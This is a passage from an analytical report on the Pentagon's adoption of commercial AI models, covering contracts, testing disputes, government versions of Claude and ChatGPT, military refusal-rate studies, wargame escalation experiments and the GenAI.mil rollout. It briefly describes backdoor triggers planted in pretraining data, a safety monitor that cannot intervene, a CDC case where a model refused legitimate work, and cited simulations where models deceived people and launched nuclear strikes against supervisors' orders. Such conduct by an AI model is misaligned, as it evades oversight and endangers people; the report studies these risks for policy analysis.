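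Even if a complete contract set no reliability threshold, that would be weak evidence that officials were indifferent to reliability at the prototype stage. A prototype is partly a way to find out what a technology can do, and officials can hardly set a sensible limit before they know how often a model fails at a task. The omission would matter more in an agreement for everyday use. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on software that recommends actions to commanders, proposes that buyers develop standards for how reliable such systems are and how easily people can monitor them. It warns that failures could lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human formally makes the decision.

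### The dispute over testing

Soon after the awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to check that the four companies' models could be trusted with military work. A defence official replied that the Department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was managing risk throughout. The official declined to say more and did not mention any tests done before signing.

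Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon took to arrange these contracts. Based on published results, she thought the commercial models would probably not meet the standards for defence systems used in critical tasks. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved the staff of its office for operational testing, which checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions.

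Khlaaf accepts that some research projects can begin without formal evaluation, but she does not think these qualified, because the CDAO had presented them as a response to critical national-security problems. She also argues that experiments can themselves do harm. If the military trains a model further on secret data, someone who can query the model may be able to extract parts of that data from its answers. An attacker might also have planted material in the enormous web datasets used for pretraining to make the model misbehave only when a certain phrase or situation comes up. She sees risk in routine office work too, since small errors in summaries and records can accumulate and reach people who make decisions about the use of force.

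Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was more sympathetic to the project. He had been the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon later merged into the CDAO. He was happy for staff to "play around" with the models, but said that operational use required confidence based on both the companies' test results and the government's own tests. He mostly objected to the official's answer. He thought "risk management practices" was too vague and that the CDAO should simply have promised to work with the companies on testing. He expected only some uses to be matters of life and death, but thought fabricated answers could also have serious consequences in intelligence analysis and operational planning.

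Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their models' weights (the models' parameters). Government engineers need the weights to examine and modify a model themselves. Otherwise, they can only send it questions and study the replies, or depend on the developer. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It offered other assurances, including its own safety testing, an international certificate for responsible AI management and high places on public rankings for resistance to manipulation. These are relevant to whether Anthropic is careful, but none measures how Claude performs on military tasks. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

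The CDAO's defence is stronger than its short reply suggested. It had committed only about $2 million to each company, and it could not test workflows that had not yet been built. Breaking Defense also reported that a Pentagon task force had studied generative AI for almost 18 months before recommending further investment. Still, the underlying models were already on the market, so officials could have tested them before signing, but they mentioned no such tests when asked.

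Days before the Department announced its award to xAI, an update led Grok to produce a series of antisemitic posts and call itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and argued that it showed how easily a company could push a model the military relied on towards a particular view. That September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary to ask what xAI was supposed to do, how the Department would use Grok, and who would be accountable if Grok caused a failure (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). She quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said that the xAI award "came out of nowhere" after officials had been considering other companies for months. The spending record, however, lists the contract as competitively awarded.

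Officials may have chosen xAI before the posts appeared, so the timing does not prove that they considered the episode and dismissed it. But they still announced the agreement within a week of the posts. A buyer that put reliability first would probably have waited, or at least explained why the failure did not matter for the planned work.

Some testing was added to the contracts later. The disputed draft of OpenAI's amendment lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of its national-security models among the company's deliverables, and the February 27, 2026, version has the same heading above fully redacted text, according to The Intercept. This is consistent with the Department's statement that evaluation would follow the awards. But the heading appears in a list of OpenAI's obligations, so at least part of the work fell to OpenAI, whereas Khlaaf had asked for an independent assessment.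 The Intercept reports no test results from the pages it received.

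## Government-specific versions and how they differ from commercial models

A developer can adapt a commercial model for a government by retraining it, which changes its parameters and so its behavior wherever it runs. The developer can also change the filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes, or rewrite the usage policy. The simplest option is to run the same model, with the same filters and policy, on computers that meet the government's security rules. Names such as "Claude Gov" and "ChatGPT Gov" do not show which of these approaches a supplier has taken. Of the five main versions sold to US agencies, only Claude Gov is clearly a different model from the one the public uses.

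### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, when national-security agencies were already using it. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a "custom set" of models based on government customers' feedback. They are better than ordinary Claude at interpreting intelligence and defence documents and cybersecurity data, and they handle more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

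The announcement does not explain how Anthropic made the models, but the company almost certainly trained them further, since moving a model to another data centre does not improve its command of a dialect. The change in refusals is clearly meant to make the models usable for analysts who work with secret documents all day. An ordinary chatbot may treat a document with a secrecy marking as a leak and decline to summarise it.

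The fullest account of Claude Gov is in the August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That account rests mostly on statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute it. According to the order, commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that aligns the model with human intentions, safeguards that watch for harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of them.

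The commercial safeguards work in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot change how the model responds, even when a request is dangerous. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and any follow-up would be up to the government or its contractors.

Secrecy explains why Anthropic can't see the scores. It doesn't explain why the monitor can't intervene, since a filter can block a prompt from inside an isolated network. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues would also need the power to block in order to stop an agent's harmful action. Either the agencies did not want a supplier's software to interrupt their work, or Anthropic assumed they would not.

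By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's work also had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic later refused to drop those two restrictions.

The court's findings also bear on the dispute over testing that followed the July 2025 agreements, because they indicate that, at least for Claude, the Pentagon did not rely only on the developer's claims. Before anyone may use a new Claude model operationally, cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it independently. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its responses with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the evaluation.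 Once installed, the model cannot change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. An upgrade requires training a replacement model, which goes through the same tests. The court's description of the tests does not include a score that a model had to reach.

#### The CDC incident

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the general commercial model of Claude for specialised work, rather than a government-specific version, and the model refused some of its prompts. The District Court did not describe the prompts. They may have been about dangerous pathogens, a legitimate subject for a disease agency but one that there is good reason to restrict in a commercial model open to strangers.

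When Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the government and its partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. Government lawyers brought up the incident repeatedly in the 2026 lawsuit, but the court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter.

This is only anecdotal evidence of how the two versions differ, because nobody is known to have given Claude Gov the same prompts. It does show that a buyer with legitimate work to do saw the more cautious setting, which reflected concern about who might misuse an answer, as a fault to be fixed.

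### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

ChatGPT Gov used GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, under OpenAI's ordinary usage policies, but agencies could run it in their own part of Microsoft's cloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), this would help them meet security and privacy rules and might speed up approval for handling sensitive data. Many agencies were already using ChatGPT before the government version was released. OpenAI counted more than 90,000 users in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies who had sent 18 million ChatGPT messages since 2024.

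OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov on January 28, 2025, two days before Los Alamos announced that it would install an o-series reasoning model. The company was thus offering office workers GPT-4o, a chat model with relatively little RL, and weapons scientists a heavily RL-trained model. One simple explanation is that GPT-4o was fast and good enough for letters and summaries, while physics problems required longer reasoning. If buyers grew warier of RL as the stakes rose, one would expect the weapons scientists to get the model with less of it.

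ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government all run on GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls them "approved versions" and reports that all three have cleared Impact Level 5. The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as both a "familiar commercial experience" and "tailored to warfighter needs". Tailoring could mean retraining the model, but it could equally mean adding standing instructions and a few templates for military paperwork.

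The GenAI.mil products may also differ from what the same companies supply elsewhere. The Intercept found that the 2025 agreements with all four developers anticipated the "iterative refinement" of models for military problems, so Google or xAI may have trained special models for other parts of the Pentagon. The terms also vary by network. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced that Google, SpaceX (xAI's owner) and other suppliers would provide AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

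| Version | Did the developer retrain the model? | Other known differences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Almost certainly | Monitor that cannot intervene; looser usage policy |
| ChatGPT Gov | No sign of it; the model was GPT-4o | Agency hosts it; ordinary usage policies |
| ChatGPT Mil | Unclear | Hosting approved for Impact Level 5 |
| Gemini for Government | Unclear | Hosting approved for Impact Level 5 |
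| Grok for Government | Unclear | Hosting approved for Impact Level 5 |

OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic when it agreed in February 2026 to supply classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it would keep full control of its "safety stack", including classifiers it could run and update itself, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. It said other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That description of other developers fits what the court later found about Claude Gov's monitor, though OpenAI was promoting its own contract. On paper, the Pentagon has therefore accepted OpenAI's ability to intervene as well as Anthropic's lack of it.

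### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The disputed version of OpenAI's contract amendment suggests that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to supply something closer to Claude Gov. The document The Intercept received, numbered P00003, defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

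OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to such language. By his account, the document was an early draft that the Department had proposed. OpenAI rejected the wording, and the Department agreed to remove it.

There were reasons to doubt this at first. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the document it had was the final one, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.

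Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked it to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was not sure. He promised an explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Another Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This does not rule out that it appeared in a contract that a later amendment replaced.

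The signed form of February 6 does not settle the dispute over what OpenAI accepted, since OpenAI could have signed a P00003 with different wording. Even if Evans is right, the Pentagon wrote the request and dropped it only when OpenAI objected, so the draft is good evidence of what at least some officials wanted.

They wanted a more obedient model, which is different from a more capable or more agentic one. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who had criticised the 2025 agreements, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. The phrase could also have a milder meaning, because ordinary models refuse a lot of military work. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help The Intercept prioritise targets for drone strikes.

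Researchers disagree about how common such refusals are, mostly because they ask different questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The model that refused most often rejected 98.2 percent of the questions outright, and some models gave evasive answers to as many as 21.3 percent. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested models on military law and doctrine, found that none refused more than 1.7 percent of questions. The few refusals tended to be on the most serious questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

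The best models on ARMOR, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 percent, which means they got about one question in twenty wrong. More reinforcement learning did not clearly help. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 92.6 percent, while DeepSeek V3, a chat model from the same pretraining with less reinforcement learning, scored 94.8 percent. That two-point gap is small and comes from one test, but a buyer who only needed answers about doctrine would have had no reason to pay for the reasoning model.

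### Whether anyone offered an untuned model

A base model has been pretrained but has had no further training, or *tuning*. It continues text instead of answering requests. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, as if completing an exam paper. This makes it awkward for office work, and no supplier is known to have marketed a frontier base model to a government. In a February 2026 statement, OpenAI ruled out providing one for the Pentagon's classified networks, saying it was not providing "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models.

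Meta came closest to offering agencies a base model, one trained almost entirely to predict text. In late 2024, it opened its open-weight Llama models to US defence and intelligence work through contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Meta publishes base versions of Llama alongside the tuned ones, so an agency could have downloaded a strong base model and run it on its own machines. Scale AI instead trained Llama 3 further to create Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's weaknesses.

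Reflection, a startup that develops open-source models, was among the companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported. Agencies could still, in principle, use open weights to build a more cautious model, but in the known example, a contractor used them to build a more military one.

### The 2024 crisis simulation

An early experiment suggests that a model with less training is a less cautious adviser. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run countries in a simulated world and counted how often they started conflicts. They compared four tuned models with GPT-4-Base, the untuned version of GPT-4. All five are now obsolete, but direct comparisons between a frontier model and its base version are rare.

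Each simulation had eight fictional nations, loosely modelled on real ones and all controlled by a single language model. On each of 14 simulated days, the model wrote out each nation's private reasoning, then sent its messages and chose up to three actions for it from a list of 27, which ranged from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. At the end of each day, a separate model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and one neutral.

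They scored actions by severity. De-escalation counted −2, neutral actions 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's daily score was the sum of its actions' scores. These are the results for the neutral scenario:

| Model | Nuclear actions (share of all actions) | Violent non-nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
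| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 5.65% | 19.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 2.00% | 20.87 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 2.58% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0.03% | 4.79 |

The base model chose nuclear weapons about once in every 14 actions, while the tuned GPT-4 never did in any scenario. Yet GPT-3.5, which was also tuned, had a slightly higher average escalation score than the base model, because the score adds up all actions and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many, most of them mild. Nuclear attacks contributed about 11 of the base model's 19 points, but less than one of GPT-3.5's 21. Tuning therefore greatly reduced the worst outcomes without reliably making a model peaceful. None of the five models showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days, and even the calmer ones kept building up their armed forces.

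The base model's reasoning was often crude. Before one nuclear attack, its output mentioned that many countries had nuclear weapons and ended, "We have it! Let's use it." This resembles an internet comment more than a strategy, and base models learn to reproduce that kind of text. Bengio and colleagues' warning that imitation alone is unsafe applies here, because a model with no goal of its own can still choose a nuclear attack if that is a plausible continuation of the text.

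Rivera and colleagues expected this result and reported the base model separately, because nobody deploys such a model commercially. They also had to omit the history of past actions from its prompts, which would otherwise have been too long, though their checks suggested that this made little difference. They warned that all their results depended on the particular prompts and rules.

### Newer simulations

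A small follow-up, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), supports that warning. Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model trained to follow instructions but given little safety training. They expected it to be hard to control. When they told the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average score fell by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks stopped. Nearly eliminating randomness in its answers lowered the score by 48 percent.

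Even before these changes, only about 0.25 percent of Mistral's actions were nuclear, close to the rate for GPT-3.5 and far below that of GPT-4-Base. Teaching a model to follow instructions may therefore prevent much of the wild behavior without extensive safety training. This is a guess based on one small model, and Elbaum and Panter changed parts of the original design. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results are better evidence that careful prompting helps than that it is enough, because ten simulation runs per setting can easily miss a rare disaster.

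Two studies by Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, give opposite impressions of more recent models. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models made one-off decisions in border disputes and other international crises, and chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne called the earlier warnings simplistic and suggested that the language of diplomacy prompted the models to act like responsible officials.

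Payne's next study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), looked at long contests instead. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more severe one to imitate an accident.

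In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. When a side used or threatened nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's action from a lower level.

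GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and lost all of those matches against the other two models, but when games had a deadline, it used the weapons every time and won 75 percent of its matches. Payne suspects that training on human preferences had taught the model to avoid escalation and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this, though he accepts that an outsider cannot prove it. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

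Payne's games reward winning, and in the open-ended ones, models that showed restraint lost. If a developer used games like these as RL tasks and scored a model on victories, training would probably make it more willing to use nuclear weapons. Training might make it less willing if the developer also subtracted points for every city destroyed. A buyer who asked only for "less RL" or "more RL" would have no control over which effect training had.

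Simple changes of wording can also alter a model's behavior. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, although the measure of escalation counted hostile rhetoric and economic pressure as well as military moves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations in which models deceived people and launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Enhanced reasoning did not reduce these risks in the simulations.

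### Less training and more caution

Together, these experiments are evidence against buying a base model in the hope that it will act cautiously. GPT-4-Base, which had no RL training, used nuclear weapons far more often than any of the tuned models in the same simulation. An agency that switched to a base model because it worried about RL, but still let the model choose actions, could easily end up with a less cautious agent.

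The GPT-4-Base result does not refute the case against RL, because the training that model lacked was mostly training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Advocates of cautious AI worry more about RL that rewards a model for completing long tasks, and this kind of RL became much more important after 2024. Payne's models had gone through later generations of training, but he did not test their base versions, so his results cannot show whether task-based RL made them more aggressive.

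Rivera and colleagues also asked the base model what a nation should do and carried out its answer in the simulation, a use that proposals such as Scientist AI are meant to avoid. A defence ministry could instead ask a predictor how likely an adversary is to retaliate after a certain strike, check the estimate against other evidence, and leave the decision to officials. The predictor might still be badly wrong. Testing it would require comparing its forecasts with the outcomes of real crises, which none of these simulations did.

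## The 30-day rule of January 2026 and what Pentagon staff received

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy on January 9, 2026, in a six-page memorandum to the department's leaders (Department of War, 2026). He called for agents in both combat and office work, and for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

Pentagon staff waited longer than 30 days for new models. On GenAI.mil, the AI website for about three million Pentagon employees, models arrived between eight weeks and almost six months after their public release. The "agents" that staff could build there were mostly chatbots with saved instructions. Slow security approval and unfinished software explain most of these delays and limits, although officials may have deliberately kept agents away from email and internal files.

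### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the Department could not work with models that were "months or years old", and told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for staff to have the latest models within 30 days of public release. This would be "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

The order covered the CDAO's arrangements with suppliers and its future purchases, so a model delivered late under an existing agreement did not necessarily breach it. The 30 days started at public release, so a developer could test a model for as long as it liked before then, but three more months of testing for military use after release would exceed the limit.

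Hegseth named one other primary criterion, "model objectivity", and gave the CDAO 90 days to write benchmarks for it. He wanted to exclude models with "ideological 'tuning'" that made their answers less truthful. He did not make reliability or ease of control a primary criterion.

The "any lawful use" clause comes from the same part of the Department of War memorandum. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave the Pentagon's head of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard language to that effect into every contract for AI services. The clause prevents a supplier from forbidding lawful uses, a demand that Anthropic refused. It does not govern how the developer trains the model, so a model could still decline a lawful request.

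Two of the memorandum's seven "pace-setting projects" are about AI agents. Enterprise Agents is meant to work out how to build and deploy them quickly and securely for office work. Agent Network is meant to develop them for managing battles and advising commanders, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

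Hegseth gave each of the seven projects six months to show something to its first users. He also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three similar projects of its own. The CDAO would rank these by speed and impact. Military exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would face a funding review. A commander who preferred to wait for more dependable tools would therefore have had to explain the delay.

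### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers or users intend. If Hegseth used the word in this sense, he was telling the Department to accept some misbehavior from its models to get them sooner, which is close to an explicit rejection of a conservative tier.

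In government offices, however, "alignment" often means that departments and policies agree with one another. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth used the word only in this sense. For example, he described his orders as "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan and told the CDAO to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" the new directives. The disputed phrase also appears in a paragraph about adoption rates and the speed of deployment. On this reading, he was telling officials not to wait for every office to agree.

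The second reading fits the wording slightly better, but people drafting an AI strategy in 2026 would probably have known the technical meaning too. The choice between the readings matters less because the rest of the Department of War memorandum weakened some of the procedures that might catch misaligned models, even if Hegseth was not thinking about them. He listed testing and certification among the areas where policies could "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He also ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the authority to waive any requirement not set by law.

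### The argument for speed

Supporters of the rule think the United States is good at inventing military technology but bad at getting it to its users. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes the competition with China as mostly a contest over adoption. China's government directs civilian universities and companies to support the armed forces, so a commercial technique can pass fairly quickly into military use. The Pentagon cannot copy that system, but it can remove the delays that keep promising experiments from spreading.

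Those delays matter more for frontier models than for most equipment. An aircraft will still be modern after a six-month approval process, but an AI developer may have replaced its model twice in that time.

Officials at the CDAO agreed. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy chief, told a conference that the military could no longer take five to ten years to adopt something new, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). His colleague Robert Malpass said he was on "team 'Go Fast'", but also praised the office's testers for working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work that involves AI. That autumn, CDAO head Cameron Stanley responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million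 users in one week* (2026).

The rule can also be defended on safety grounds. Hegseth wrote that frontier models were becoming "more robust every day", and if newer models make fewer mistakes, an agency that keeps an old one is taking the greater risk. OpenAI's tests only partly support this, since its models have not steadily improved at staying within their instructions. A buyer that takes every release within a month will get the bad updates along with the good ones, and will have little time to tell them apart.

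### Objections to the rule

The Foreign Policy Research Institute supports the strategy but describes three ways it could fail. Hegseth ordered offices to share much more data for AI projects, which gives spies and hackers more places to find it. The 30-day rule could make the Pentagon more dependent on a few large developers and raises questions about who is responsible when suppliers keep updating a model that many military systems use. The institute considers enforcement the hardest problem, because officials who approve software for one network may refuse to rely on another office's approval.

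The institute recommends that when the Barrier Removal Board waives a requirement, the board should also require continuous evaluation of the system and records that an auditor can check. It also recommends that the Pentagon measure "rollback time", the time it takes to return to the previous version after an update goes wrong. This would be especially useful under a 30-day rule, because more faults would be found only after staff had started using the model.

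Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticizes Hegseth for not mentioning the ethical use of AI. It interprets "any lawful use" as replacing "meaningful human control", a special standard for autonomy in war, with the ordinary law on the use of force. But Hegseth did not cancel the Pentagon's older preference for human control, so commanders could disagree about whether it still applies.

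The same article points out that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial frontier models. Hegseth added named projects, deadlines and a much more hostile attitude to restrictions.

### What Congress required

Three weeks before Hegseth signed the memorandum, the president signed the defence authorisation act for 2026, which partly runs counter to the memorandum. Section 1533 requires a team drawn from across the Department to assess and oversee AI models. According to Courtney, the Pentagon had to set up the team by June 2026, and the team must write performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

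Section 1512 gave the Department 180 days to write a security policy on threats such as jailbreaks, in which a user words prompts to get around a model's restrictions, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model reads. Section 1513 requires risk-based security standards. Congress also ordered isolated environments for trying out AI, known as sandboxes, and an AI Futures Steering Committee.

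The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because its authority covers only non-statutory requirements. But according to Courtney, the act sets no waiting period before the Pentagon deploys a model. Officials must meet both the deadline and the assessment requirements, and neither Hegseth nor Congress told the Army, Navy and Air Force how to do both.

Courtney sees the lack of shared standards as a main obstacle. Before military testers approve an AI system, they increasingly ask for an assurance case, a structured argument with test evidence that the system is trustworthy enough for a particular job. Each service decides how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force has approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy can ignore that evidence when considering the model for ship turbines. Courtney proposes a permanent certification process with several levels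 of scrutiny, and wants testers to attack the systems deliberately as part of normal evaluation. By contrast, the Barrier Removal Board only handles obstacles one at a time, after someone has encountered them.

### How late the models were

GenAI.mil is the best public test of the 30-day rule, because outsiders can compare when models appeared there with when developers released them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, opened the site on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government. He promised that three million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

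Google came closest to meeting the rule. Commercial customers received Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and GenAI.mil users received it in late April. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said they were getting it "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers" (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). Pentagon users had already had a preview version for several weeks. If a preview counts as deployment, Google may have met or nearly met the deadline. The Pentagon added Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model, in the same update (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026). Google had released that model in December.

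ChatGPT took far longer. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version for the site, and the company later expected it to be ready in early July. It went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement.

The Pentagon's version also ran an old model. A person familiar with the work told Vincent that staff were using "5.4 Terra" and would soon get GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI introduced the Terra label only with GPT-5.6, so the person probably meant GPT-5.4 or a smaller version of it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in March, after work on the Pentagon's version began, so its engineers must have chosen that model, or switched to it, partway through.

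OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on July 9 (Polinder, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*), so the promised upgrade was already more than three weeks past the 30-day limit when ChatGPT Mil opened. Vincent's source called GPT-5.6 Terra the company's most advanced model, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) ranks Terra below Sol and shows it performing about as well as the older GPT-5.5.

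| Model | Public release | Arrival on GenAI.mil | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026, after a preview | About 8 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | April 2026 | Over 4 months |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | August 31, 2026 | Almost 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 9, 2026 | Promised "soon" on August 31 | At least 53 days |

Grok is not in the table because the Pentagon did not name the version it installed. Hegseth announced on January 12 that Grok was coming to the Pentagon's networks. It reached GenAI.mil 231 days later, on the same day as ChatGPT.

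### Why ChatGPT took so long

A defence official told Nextgov that the Pentagon could not put controlled unclassified information into a commercial model, so engineers had to build ChatGPT Mil in a separate environment. A former official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". The engineers have to find enough computing power, track what each user may see, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate users' requests.

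The model also has to satisfy two agencies. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, builds the environment. The National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could break in or the model could escape. Researchers worried about losing control of AI would want the NSA's check too, but it concerns the model's containment, and the former official did not suggest that anyone had considered using a weaker or less agentic model to pass it.

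Google had a technical advantage. According to Dahut, it separates government data from commercial data with software, while some competitors use physically separate data centres. Google can therefore get approval for its ordinary commercial software and bring updates to government users more quickly. Dahut was promoting Google's product, but her explanation fits the dates, since Google delivered first. She described the model it delivered as Google's "most capable model, period".

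### What staff could do with an agent

GenAI.mil began as a place to chat with Gemini. On March 10, 2026, the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build an assistant by describing it in ordinary language. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said the agents could "perform multi-step tasks" and draw on several sources of data, with "no coding experience needed". It suggested using them to draft reports after an operation, turn images into memos and analyse financial data. Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026) says Google offered the tool only for unclassified work.

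By mid-April, staff had built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks. An official told Breaking Defense that staff had used them in 1.1 million sessions, each being one person using one agent once. That is about 11 sessions per agent. Staff averaged about 180,000 sessions a week when the site had some 1.3 million users, so at most one user in seven could have run an agent in a typical week. Some of the most popular agents drafted routine staff documents, which a person was supposed to review before submitting.

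Yet in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official with access to GenAI.mil complained in September of being unable to build agents at all. The official said the site had no API access and did not work inside an email inbox. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests directly to a model. Programmers need one to build an agent that works across several programs. The article's top photograph shows members of the CDAO's GenAI.mil task force training sailors to build AI agents at Pearl Harbor in July.

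The two sides almost certainly meant different things by "agent". Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had tried Agent Designer and described it in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* as largely a way to customise a chatbot. A user writes instructions, uploads reference documents and starts a conversation. Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a news briefing every morning, but it could not email the briefing to him or his team. It had access to public sources and uploaded files, but not to email or SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices keep their documents.

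Schaeffer's scheduled briefing barely qualifies as the work of an agent, and most of what he described doesn't, because the user still has to move results between programs. The official who spoke to Vincent compared GenAI.mil with a personal Claude subscription, which could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. By that standard, the sailors at Pearl Harbor were learning to build tools that fell short of being agents.

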